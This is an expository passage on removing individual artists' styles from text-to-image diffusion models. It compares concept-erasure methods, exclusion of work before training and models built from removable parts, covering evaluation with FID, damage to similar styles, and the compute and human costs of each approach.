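Developers often report FID on COCO as evidence that an erasure left the rest of the model intact. FID turns each picture into a list of features and compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of two sets of pictures:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Every term in the formula summarizes a whole set of images, which on COCO usually means thousands of pictures of subjects such as streets, kitchens and pets. The captions describe everyday photographs and are unlikely to produce images in Pissarro's style, so a model could lose his style completely and get almost the same score.

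FID can improve while a model gets worse at other things. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at η = 1, the FID on COCO improved from 14.50 to 13.68. The average CLIP score barely changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1585, but the model became 7% less accurate on ordinary objects. They suggest that the FID improved because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that avoids nudity produces pictures more like the reference set.

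A good FID rules out a general collapse, like the one that occurred when UCE was used to erase 500 artists, but it doesn't show whether the model can still produce Pissarro's style after Monet's is removed. Checking that requires prompting for Pissarro and looking at the results.

### What exclusion does to other artists

Leaving one artist out of training should do very little harm to other styles, because the model still learns them from the other artists' pictures. An illustrator with 1,000 pictures accounts for about one in 600,000 of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, and even Van Gogh's 213,000 make up less than 0.04%. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, retain-only models kept 93% accuracy on other styles, against 72 to 81% for ESD. Those models left styles out of fine-tuning only, so for a model trained from scratch, the limited harm is inferred from the artist's small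 share of the training data.

Leaving out a whole category does more damage. Blank Canvas Diffusion, trained on almost no art, had nearly twice Stable Diffusion 1.4's FID on everyday photographs. The missing art can't be the only reason, because the model also had far fewer training pictures and a different text encoder.

Other claims about this kind of damage rest on weaker evidence. Gandikota and colleagues mention users' reports that the filtering for Stable Diffusion 2.0 made pictures worse, but that release also changed the text encoder, which may have been the cause. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) says that naive filtering often discards vast amounts of data and lowers image quality, but it cites earlier work for this and does not measure it.

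A filter aimed at one artist can also remove too much. Most of what Ren and colleagues' art filters discarded contained no art. If a filter targeted one painter's style, the work it wrongly discarded would mostly be by painters with similar styles.

Even a modest error rate could matter to a less prolific artist. Suppose a fantasy painter has 300 captioned pictures in the training data and is happy for developers to use them. If a filter for Rutkowski's style wrongly removes a third, 200 remain. Verma and colleagues estimate the imitation threshold for modern artists in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 212 pictures, so the model might no longer learn to connect this painter's name with a style. The threshold is only a rough guide, but painters with a few hundred pictures have the smallest margin above it.

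This would be a real loss for an artist who has agreed to the use of their work, perhaps for payment. The developer can reduce the risk by exempting artists who have opted in, or by removing only known copies of Rutkowski's pictures and accepting that the filter will miss some. The developer can also check what the filter removed and restore any pictures removed by mistake before training starts. Erasure leaves no record of what else it affected, so the damage appears only when someone tests the affected names.

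### The price of a more thorough removal

In *EraseBench*, the methods that removed the target painter's style most thoroughly also did the most damage to the styles of similar painters. All five methods rank in the same order on both measures. Some of the differences in erasure are too small to be meaningful, such as the one between UCE and MACE, but the gap between UCE and Receler is large on both measures.

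The same pattern appears within ESD as its strength setting η increases, though only for nudity and objects. At η = 3, ESD-u removed 88% of nudity and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 14%. Raising η to 10 removed only four more percentage points of nudity but lowered object accuracy by another 20 points.

A better method can still remove the target style more reliably while doing less damage to other styles. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that on ten styles from the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, ACE removed the target style in 100% of pictures and kept 98% accuracy on the others. ESD removed it in 95.5% and kept 81% accuracy. The researchers then had the methods choose training examples by concentrating on the starting noises that still produced the unwanted style. ESD's scores rose to 96% for removal and 84% for accuracy on other styles.

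The benchmark probably makes the problem look easier than it is for real artists. Receler kept 84% accuracy on the benchmark's other styles, but 23% on similar painters in *EraseBench*. ACE was nearly perfect on the benchmark, but when the target was McKernan, it changed the 24 other artists' pictures as much as ESD did. Some of the benchmark's styles are as different as Byzantine and Crayon, and it is much harder to remove one fantasy illustrator's style while keeping that of another who uses the same subjects and colours.

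The unavoidable damage depends on what the artist wants removed. A developer can disable Rutkowski's name while protecting other names, but preventing any description from producing his look will also weaken other fantasy painters' styles.

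## What each approach costs

Cost is the usual reason for erasing a style instead of training a new model without it. Kumari and colleagues call retraining impractical, and Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, call its cost exorbitant. This is fair for a finished model, but a developer who leaves the work out before training starts has nothing to retrain. A comparison has to include finding the artist's works, training, checking the result, and repeating all of this when the next artist asks.

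### The price of a training run

Ren and colleagues compare three models by hours of computing on an A100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia.

| Model | Training pictures | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 600 million | 150,000 |
| CommonCanvas | 30 million | 73,800 |
| Blank Canvas Diffusion | 9 million | 11,432 |

Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 would take 17 years on a single A100, or about 24 days on 256. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $300,000, compared with about $23,000 for Blank Canvas Diffusion, which was much weaker on everyday photographs. These figures leave out staff, data and failed attempts.

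Small models have since become far cheaper to train. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025) describes a method that hides up to 75% of each picture's patches during training, which reduced the cost of training a model to $1,890. A March post on Hugging Face (2026) described a 24-hour training run on 32 H200 processors that cost about $1,500. In November, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) reported in *Asuka-FM* that they had trained a 206-million-parameter model for $49, in 149 hours on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 0.609 out of 1 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for.

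The lowest prices don't cover all the work. *Stretching Each Dollar* doesn't count encoding the captions and compressing the pictures, because a developer can reuse the results in later runs. Rodrigo González and colleagues used a ready-made text encoder and the autoencoder from FLUX.2, a commercial model. A developer who copied them could leave an artist's work out of the new training data and still rely on an autoencoder that may have learned from that work. The autoencoder has no access to names, so it wouldn't connect the artist's name to a style, but the artist could still object to the use.

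A small training set also makes an artist's work easier to leave out. Rodrigo González and colleagues used a training set of 625,000 pictures. If a developer drew that many at random from a collection of 600 million, an illustrator with 1,000 pictures in the collection would have about one in the sample. The model would probably never learn the illustrator's name, and searching the sample would be quick.

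Retraining a model good enough for a company that sells images is expensive. *Z-Image* (2025) puts the whole training process for its model, one of the recent ones for which Duan and Chen built style adapters, at 314,000 hours on H800 processors and just under $630,000. No company will pay that each time an artist asks to be left out. But many companies train a new model every year or so anyway, and can then leave out the work of everyone who has asked.

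### The price of an erasure

Kumari and colleagues say that concept ablation takes about five minutes per concept. In *GrOCE*, Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) timed it at 8,529 seconds for ten concepts on one A100, or about 14 minutes each. Preparing the data took 7,582 seconds and fine-tuning took 947, so the five-minute figure probably excludes most of the time spent generating the training pictures. For styles, though, a developer can reuse the same pictures for many artists and change only the name in the captions.

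Each of ESD's 1,000 steps can also be slow, because it involves partly generating a picture, which can take dozens of passes through the network.

Other methods take seconds. Han, Ge and colleagues timed MACE at 389 seconds for ten concepts, a method called SPEED at 6 seconds, and their own, GrOCE, at 1.7. GrOCE is fast because it removes words related to the unwanted concept from the prompt and doesn't change the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reports changing a model's weights to erase 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds, but gives no such time for artists' styles.

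Even at 14 minutes, concept ablation is more than 600,000 times faster than training Stable Diffusion 1.4, but that ratio compares a small change to a finished model with training one from scratch. Murata and colleagues provide the only matched timings, on one H100 processor with the same 16 styles. Fine-tuning 16 copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with one style left out, took 43 hours 15 minutes, or 2 hours 42 minutes per style. Erasing the 16 styles took 7 hours 18 minutes, or 27 minutes per style, which is about six times as fast.

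Erasure saved less time than its shorter training suggests. Each leave-one-out model trained for 10,000 steps on 32 pictures at a time, and each erasure ran for 2,000 steps on four at a time, so erasure processed a fortieth as many pictures. But it takes more work per picture, because it also needs predictions from the unedited model, and small batches use a processor less efficiently.

A ratio of six is also much too low for an artist whose work was in the original training data, because making the leave-one-out models meant repeating only the fine-tuning. When Murata and colleagues trained small models from scratch on CIFAR-10, ten leave-one-out models took 206 hours 52 minutes. Erasing the same ten kinds of object took 1 hour 7 minutes, so it was about 185 times faster. The ratio grows with the length of the original training, because longer training doesn't make erasure slower. The erased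 models were only a partial substitute for the leave-one-out models, particularly for styles.

### Before and after training

A worked example shows how much the timing of a request matters. Take a model like Stable Diffusion 1.4, and assume that:

- processor time costs $2 an hour, and a full training run takes 150,000 hours
- one processor can turn 1,000 pictures a second into searchable vectors, so 600 million pictures take 167 hours, once
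- erasing a style takes 14 minutes of processor time
- each request also takes an hour of someone's time, at $50, to review the search results or inspect the erased model's pictures

| Artists asking | Exclusion before training | Exclusion afterwards, one retraining for all | Exclusion afterwards, one retraining each | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $380 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $50 |
| 100 | $5,300 | $305,000 | $30 million | $5,000 |
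| 10,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 | $3 billion | $505,000 |

Whether 100 or 10,000 artists ask before training, excluding their work costs almost the same as erasing their styles afterwards, because nearly all the money pays for people's time. If software could do the checking for $1 an artist, excluding 10,000 artists' work would cost about $10,000 and erasing their styles about $15,000. The usual claim that erasure is far cheaper is therefore true only once training has begun. Requests for exclusion need to arrive before training starts, so one that arrives a week before release is too late.

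Once a model has been trained, the cost of removing an artist's work by retraining depends on how many requests the developer handles together. Retraining for one artist costs $300,000, but if 10,000 artists share a retraining, it costs $30 each. If the developer was going to train a replacement anyway, the only added cost is the search for the artists' work. Grouping requests means artists have to wait, perhaps for months, while people go on using the old model.

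The last row of the example favors erasure because it assumes that the model still works after 10,000 styles are erased. The largest successful test so far covered 1,000.

### Many artists at once, or one after another

Erasing many styles at once can ruin a model or do no measurable harm, depending on the method and its settings. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports a test in which several methods erased 100 artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unedited model had an FID of 14.04 on everyday scenes (lower is better). UCE raised it to 77.72, a sign of severe damage, while MACE lowered it to 12.71. But UCE's developers erased 100 artists with little loss when they gave it a long list of other artists to keep, so different settings may explain the gap. MACE's good score covers only everyday scenes, and in *EraseBench* MACE damaged other painters' styles.

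Erasing two styles may harm a model's other styles only a little more than erasing one. *GRACE* (2026) reports results for the Co-Erasing method, using FID to measure how much pictures in other painters' styles changed. For Monet, the FID was 82 after erasing Van Gogh alone, 94 after erasing Picasso alone and 105 after erasing both. For Rembrandt, it was 89, 90 and 100.

Erasures can also weaken one another. *HyperErase* uses a network to produce the weight changes for each erasure, then combines those changes. With 14 concepts combined, the removal became much less effective unless the researchers corrected the size of the changes. A developer erasing many artists' styles therefore has to recheck the earlier erasures after adding the last one.

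Removal requests will usually arrive one at a time. Han, Sun and colleagues used ESD to remove the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Cézanne from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in that order, starting each erasure from the model the previous one had produced. The pictures gradually matched their prompts less well. After Picasso's removal, a prompt for sunflowers produced mostly portraits, with sunflowers as a minor element. Eleven participants ranked pictures from three models by how well they matched the prompt, with 1 as the best. ESD's average rank was 2.27 after one removal and 2.96 after four, which means participants ranked it last almost every time by then.

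Han, Sun and colleagues' method, CCRT, adds a second term to ESD's loss that penalises changes in the model's output for prompts about ordinary things. It chooses those prompts by searching for things on which the edited model differs most from the original. After four removals, CCRT had an average rank of 1.78 for matching the prompt, but participants ranked ESD ahead of it for removing the style (1.31 against 1.70, where lower is better). CCRT is also slower. The researchers call its running time reasonable, but plot it on a scale that goes up to 200 minutes.

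All four of those painters are dead and heavily represented in the training data. In the same paper, UCE failed to remove Van Gogh's style but succeeded with two less famous contemporary illustrators, Andrew Ferez and Antonio J. Manzanedo. Han, Sun and colleagues think the model had learned Van Gogh's style too deeply because it was trained on so many of his pictures. They show only a few images, but if the pattern holds, a typical artist's request would be easier to carry out than the benchmarks suggest.

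Starting again from the original weights after each request avoids the build-up of errors, and costs almost nothing with a method that takes seconds. With concept ablation it gets expensive, because the nth request requires n erasures:

total erasures = 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

Erasing one style takes 14 minutes. If each new request meant erasing all the earlier styles again, 100 requests would take about 1,200 hours of processor time, or $2,400. After about 1,125 requests, the total would pass the 150,000 hours needed to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 from scratch. Handling requests in monthly batches would avoid most of this repeated work.

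Checking grows in the same way, since every new version of the model must be tested on all the names already erased and on the artists whose styles should remain. Pham and colleagues used 960 prompts for the second test. If Han, Ge and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per concept for concept ablation, each picture took about three-quarters of a second. At that rate, generating one picture for each of the 960 prompts would take 12 minutes, nearly as long as the erasure, not counting the time spent looking at the pictures.

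### Models with removable parts

A developer who expects removal requests after training can build the model so that part of it is easy to remove. In the basic version, which *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes, the developer divides the training data into separate groups, called shards, and trains one model on each. To remove a picture, the developer retrains or drops only the model whose shard contained it. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 consisted of 100 equal parts, retraining one might take 1,500 hours and cost $3,000, instead of $300,000 for the whole model.

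*Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023) applies this idea to image generators. Its compartmentalised diffusion models have a separate set of weights, or a separate adapter, for each source of data. Diffusion models suit this because of how their predictions combine. Let λᵢ be the share of the training pictures that come from source i, and pᵢ(zₜ) the probability of a noisy latent zₜ among that source's pictures. For the whole collection:

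p(zₜ) = Σ λᵢ pᵢ(zₜ)

Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives:

∇log p(zₜ) = Σ wᵢ ∇log pᵢ(zₜ), where wᵢ = λᵢ pᵢ(zₜ) / p(zₜ)

The noise predictions are proportional to these gradients, so the full model's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions from its parts:

ε̂ = Σ wᵢ ε̂ᵢ

Suppose a model has three parts, one for each source of training data, and they predict 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 for one number in the latent. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined prediction is 0.23. To remove the third source, the developer deletes its part and rescales the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375, which gives about 0.14. If each part were perfect, a model trained without that source would make the same prediction.

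When a model is split into separately trained parts, each part learns from less data and misses whatever it could have learned by comparing its pictures with those used to train the others. The paper's remedy is a "safe" set of training data that every part can use, presumably pictures nobody will ask to withdraw. The developer also has to run several parts for each picture, although adapters and parallel processing reduce the overhead. One advantage for artists is that a platform can train an adapter on its own computers and send only the adapter to the developer, so the pictures never leave the platform.

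*Diffusion Soup* (2024) avoids the running cost by averaging the weights of the separately trained models into one. For n models with weights Wᵢ, removing model k means taking it out of the average:

W_without k = (nW − Wₖ)/(n − 1)

The averaged model needs no more memory or time than any one of the models averaged to make it. In a test on datasets chosen to improve the look of the pictures, it beat both the individual models and a single model trained on all the data together. Leaving any one model out of the average made little difference to quality. However, all the individual models started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so removing one leaves whatever Stable Diffusion 2.1 had already learned from an artist's pictures.

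The main difficulty in removing a single artist is getting all their work into one removable part, or shard, of the training data. *AI Model Disgorgement* warns that small or uniform shards give weak models, and a shard with one illustrator's 1,000 pictures would be both. A shard for a whole platform, such as ArtStation, is more practical, but dropping that shard would remove thousands of artists who hadn't asked, and retraining it without the one artist would take longer. Copies of the artist's pictures from other sites would also remain in other shards. If the developer instead spread the 1,000 pictures at random over 100 shards, almost every shard would contain some, and removing them would mean retraining the whole model. To group the artist's pictures in one shard, the developer has to find them all before training, which is most of the work of leaving them out.

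Building a model from separable parts, each trained on different files, works better for licensing than for individual complaints. If a picture agency's contract ends, the developer knows which files the agency supplied and can remove the part trained on them. The developer has to plan for this before training, so it doesn't help with models that already exist.

### Who pays

The developer's costs don't include the time artists spend opting out. If the developer relies on a register of individual works, as Spawning's website did, an illustrator with 1,000 pictures who spends a minute finding and marking each one needs nearly 17 hours. For 10,000 such illustrators, that is about 167,000 hours. At the $50 an hour used above, that time is worth $8.3 million, far more than the cost of retraining the model. Tools that accept a whole portfolio would greatly reduce the time needed, and a platform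 can opt out all its members at once. A developer could also take a few examples from each artist and do the search itself, which takes an hour in the worked example.

Erasure takes artists less work at first than keeping their art out of training, since they only have to give a name. But before they can request it, they have to find out that a model imitates them, and they have to check each company's model separately. They may also want to test each new version, because they have the most reason to check whether the style has come back.

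When an erasure goes wrong, users get worse pictures, and a fantasy painter who never asked for an erasure may lose commissions from people who used the model to discover or try out styles like theirs. The painter may also lose licence payments if these depend on how often users request the style. The developer can reduce these risks only by spending more on tests.
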